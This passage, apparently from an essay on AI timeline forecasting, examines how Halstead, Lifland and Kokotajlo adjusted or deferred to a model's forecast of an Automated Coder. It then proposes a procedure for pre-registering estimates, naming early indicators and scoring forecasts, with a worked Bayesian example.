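Halstead wrote that the model "feels too confident" and took about ten points off each probability instead of using the formula. If we apply the formula backwards, his final numbers fit very different opinions about AI. If he thought the model had a 75% chance of being sound, his fallback probabilities would have to be 30% for 2030 and about 50% for 2035. If he gave the model only a 50% chance, they would have to be 50% and about 70%.

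Cutting a forecast from 70% to 60% requires at least a one-in-seven chance that the model is flawed, even if the fallback forecast is zero.

Halstead also gave reasons, some for an earlier date and some for a later one. Early results suggested that Claude Opus 5 judges research directions about as well as human experts on a set of checkable tasks, and he expected more spending on AI than the model's data included. Both would make the date earlier. But AI's usefulness to programmers might grow more slowly if its reliability doesn't keep up with its skill, and unforeseen mistakes should push the median later. Even a reader who accepts all these reasons can't tell from them why they add up to ten points.

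Lifland is happiest with his first adjustment, which moved his date later to allow for unknown problems. In December 2025 he wrote that the adjusted date looked more accurate than the model's. He was judging by an improved version of the model, since no superhuman coder had arrived. His estimates then moved earlier during 2026. The adjustment may yet prove right, but nobody has scored it.

Kokotajlo instead deferred to the model. In December 2025, the new model conflicted with his sense that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years off. He decided that his intuition was probably at fault, and wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says". This is a surprising choice for someone whose best-known success was intuitive. It made his dates later, but within a year he had moved them earlier again as new evidence came in. If AI keeps to its present pace, he may have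 been wrong to defer. But a few months of news is too little to judge fairly, and much of what changed his mind was a set of measurements he then put into the model.

A forecaster who can add any adjustment she likes can make any model's forecast match her original opinion. Her unexplained judgement then enters at the last step instead of through the inputs, so the relocation objection applies there.

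The forecast still depends on judgement, but the model makes that judgement easier to criticise. Lifland's 2032 date was entirely a judgement before the model existed. With the model, critics could see that about a year and a half of it was his own adjustment, and could argue about that separately. The formula splits the judgement further, into a probability that the model is flawed and a fallback forecast to use if it is. Someone who writes down both before running the model can't choose them to get the date she prefers. Unfortunately, none of the modellers has published them.

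### A working procedure

A forecaster who wants to get something out of a model, and to find out later whether she did, could work like this:

1. **Write down the unaided estimate first.** Give 10%, 50% and 90% dates, and the chance that the technology never arrives. After seeing the model's answer, nobody can reliably remember what she thought before. This estimate can also serve as the fallback.
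2. **Set the inputs before seeing any results.** Fix the chance that the model is sound at the same time. Better still, ask other people for the inputs without telling them what the model is for.
3. **Change the form as well as the numbers.** Try a steady curve, an accelerating one and one that levels off, and a different quantity altogether. If the date moves more between curves than within any of them, the range from a single curve is too narrow.
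4. **Name some early indicators.** Choose things that will be known within a year or two, with exact thresholds and a named source, and give each a probability under the model and under the fallback.
5. **Score everything, including the adjustment.** Keep Brier scores for the unaided estimate, the raw model and the adjusted forecast, and compare all three with a simple extension of the trend.

The fourth step matters most, and the uplift rule from the previous section gives a simple example. If AI doubled programmers' speed in August 2026 and the gain doubles every five months, they should be working about 6.3 times as fast by August 2027. If the gain doubles only every ten months, they should be working about 3.3 times as fast. A forecaster could therefore ask whether a named survey will show an uplift above 5 by then. Revenue might be a cleaner indicator than a survey.

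Suppose she gives this a 60% chance if the model is sound and 20% if it is flawed, and starts with 75% trust in the model. If the uplift passes 5, her trust should rise to

(0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 90%.

If it doesn't, her trust should fall to 60%. If the model still gives 70% and the fallback 30%, her chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 becomes 66% in the first case and 54% in the second. She would also change the model's inputs, which would move the answer further, but she has decided in advance what would make her trust the model less, and by how much.
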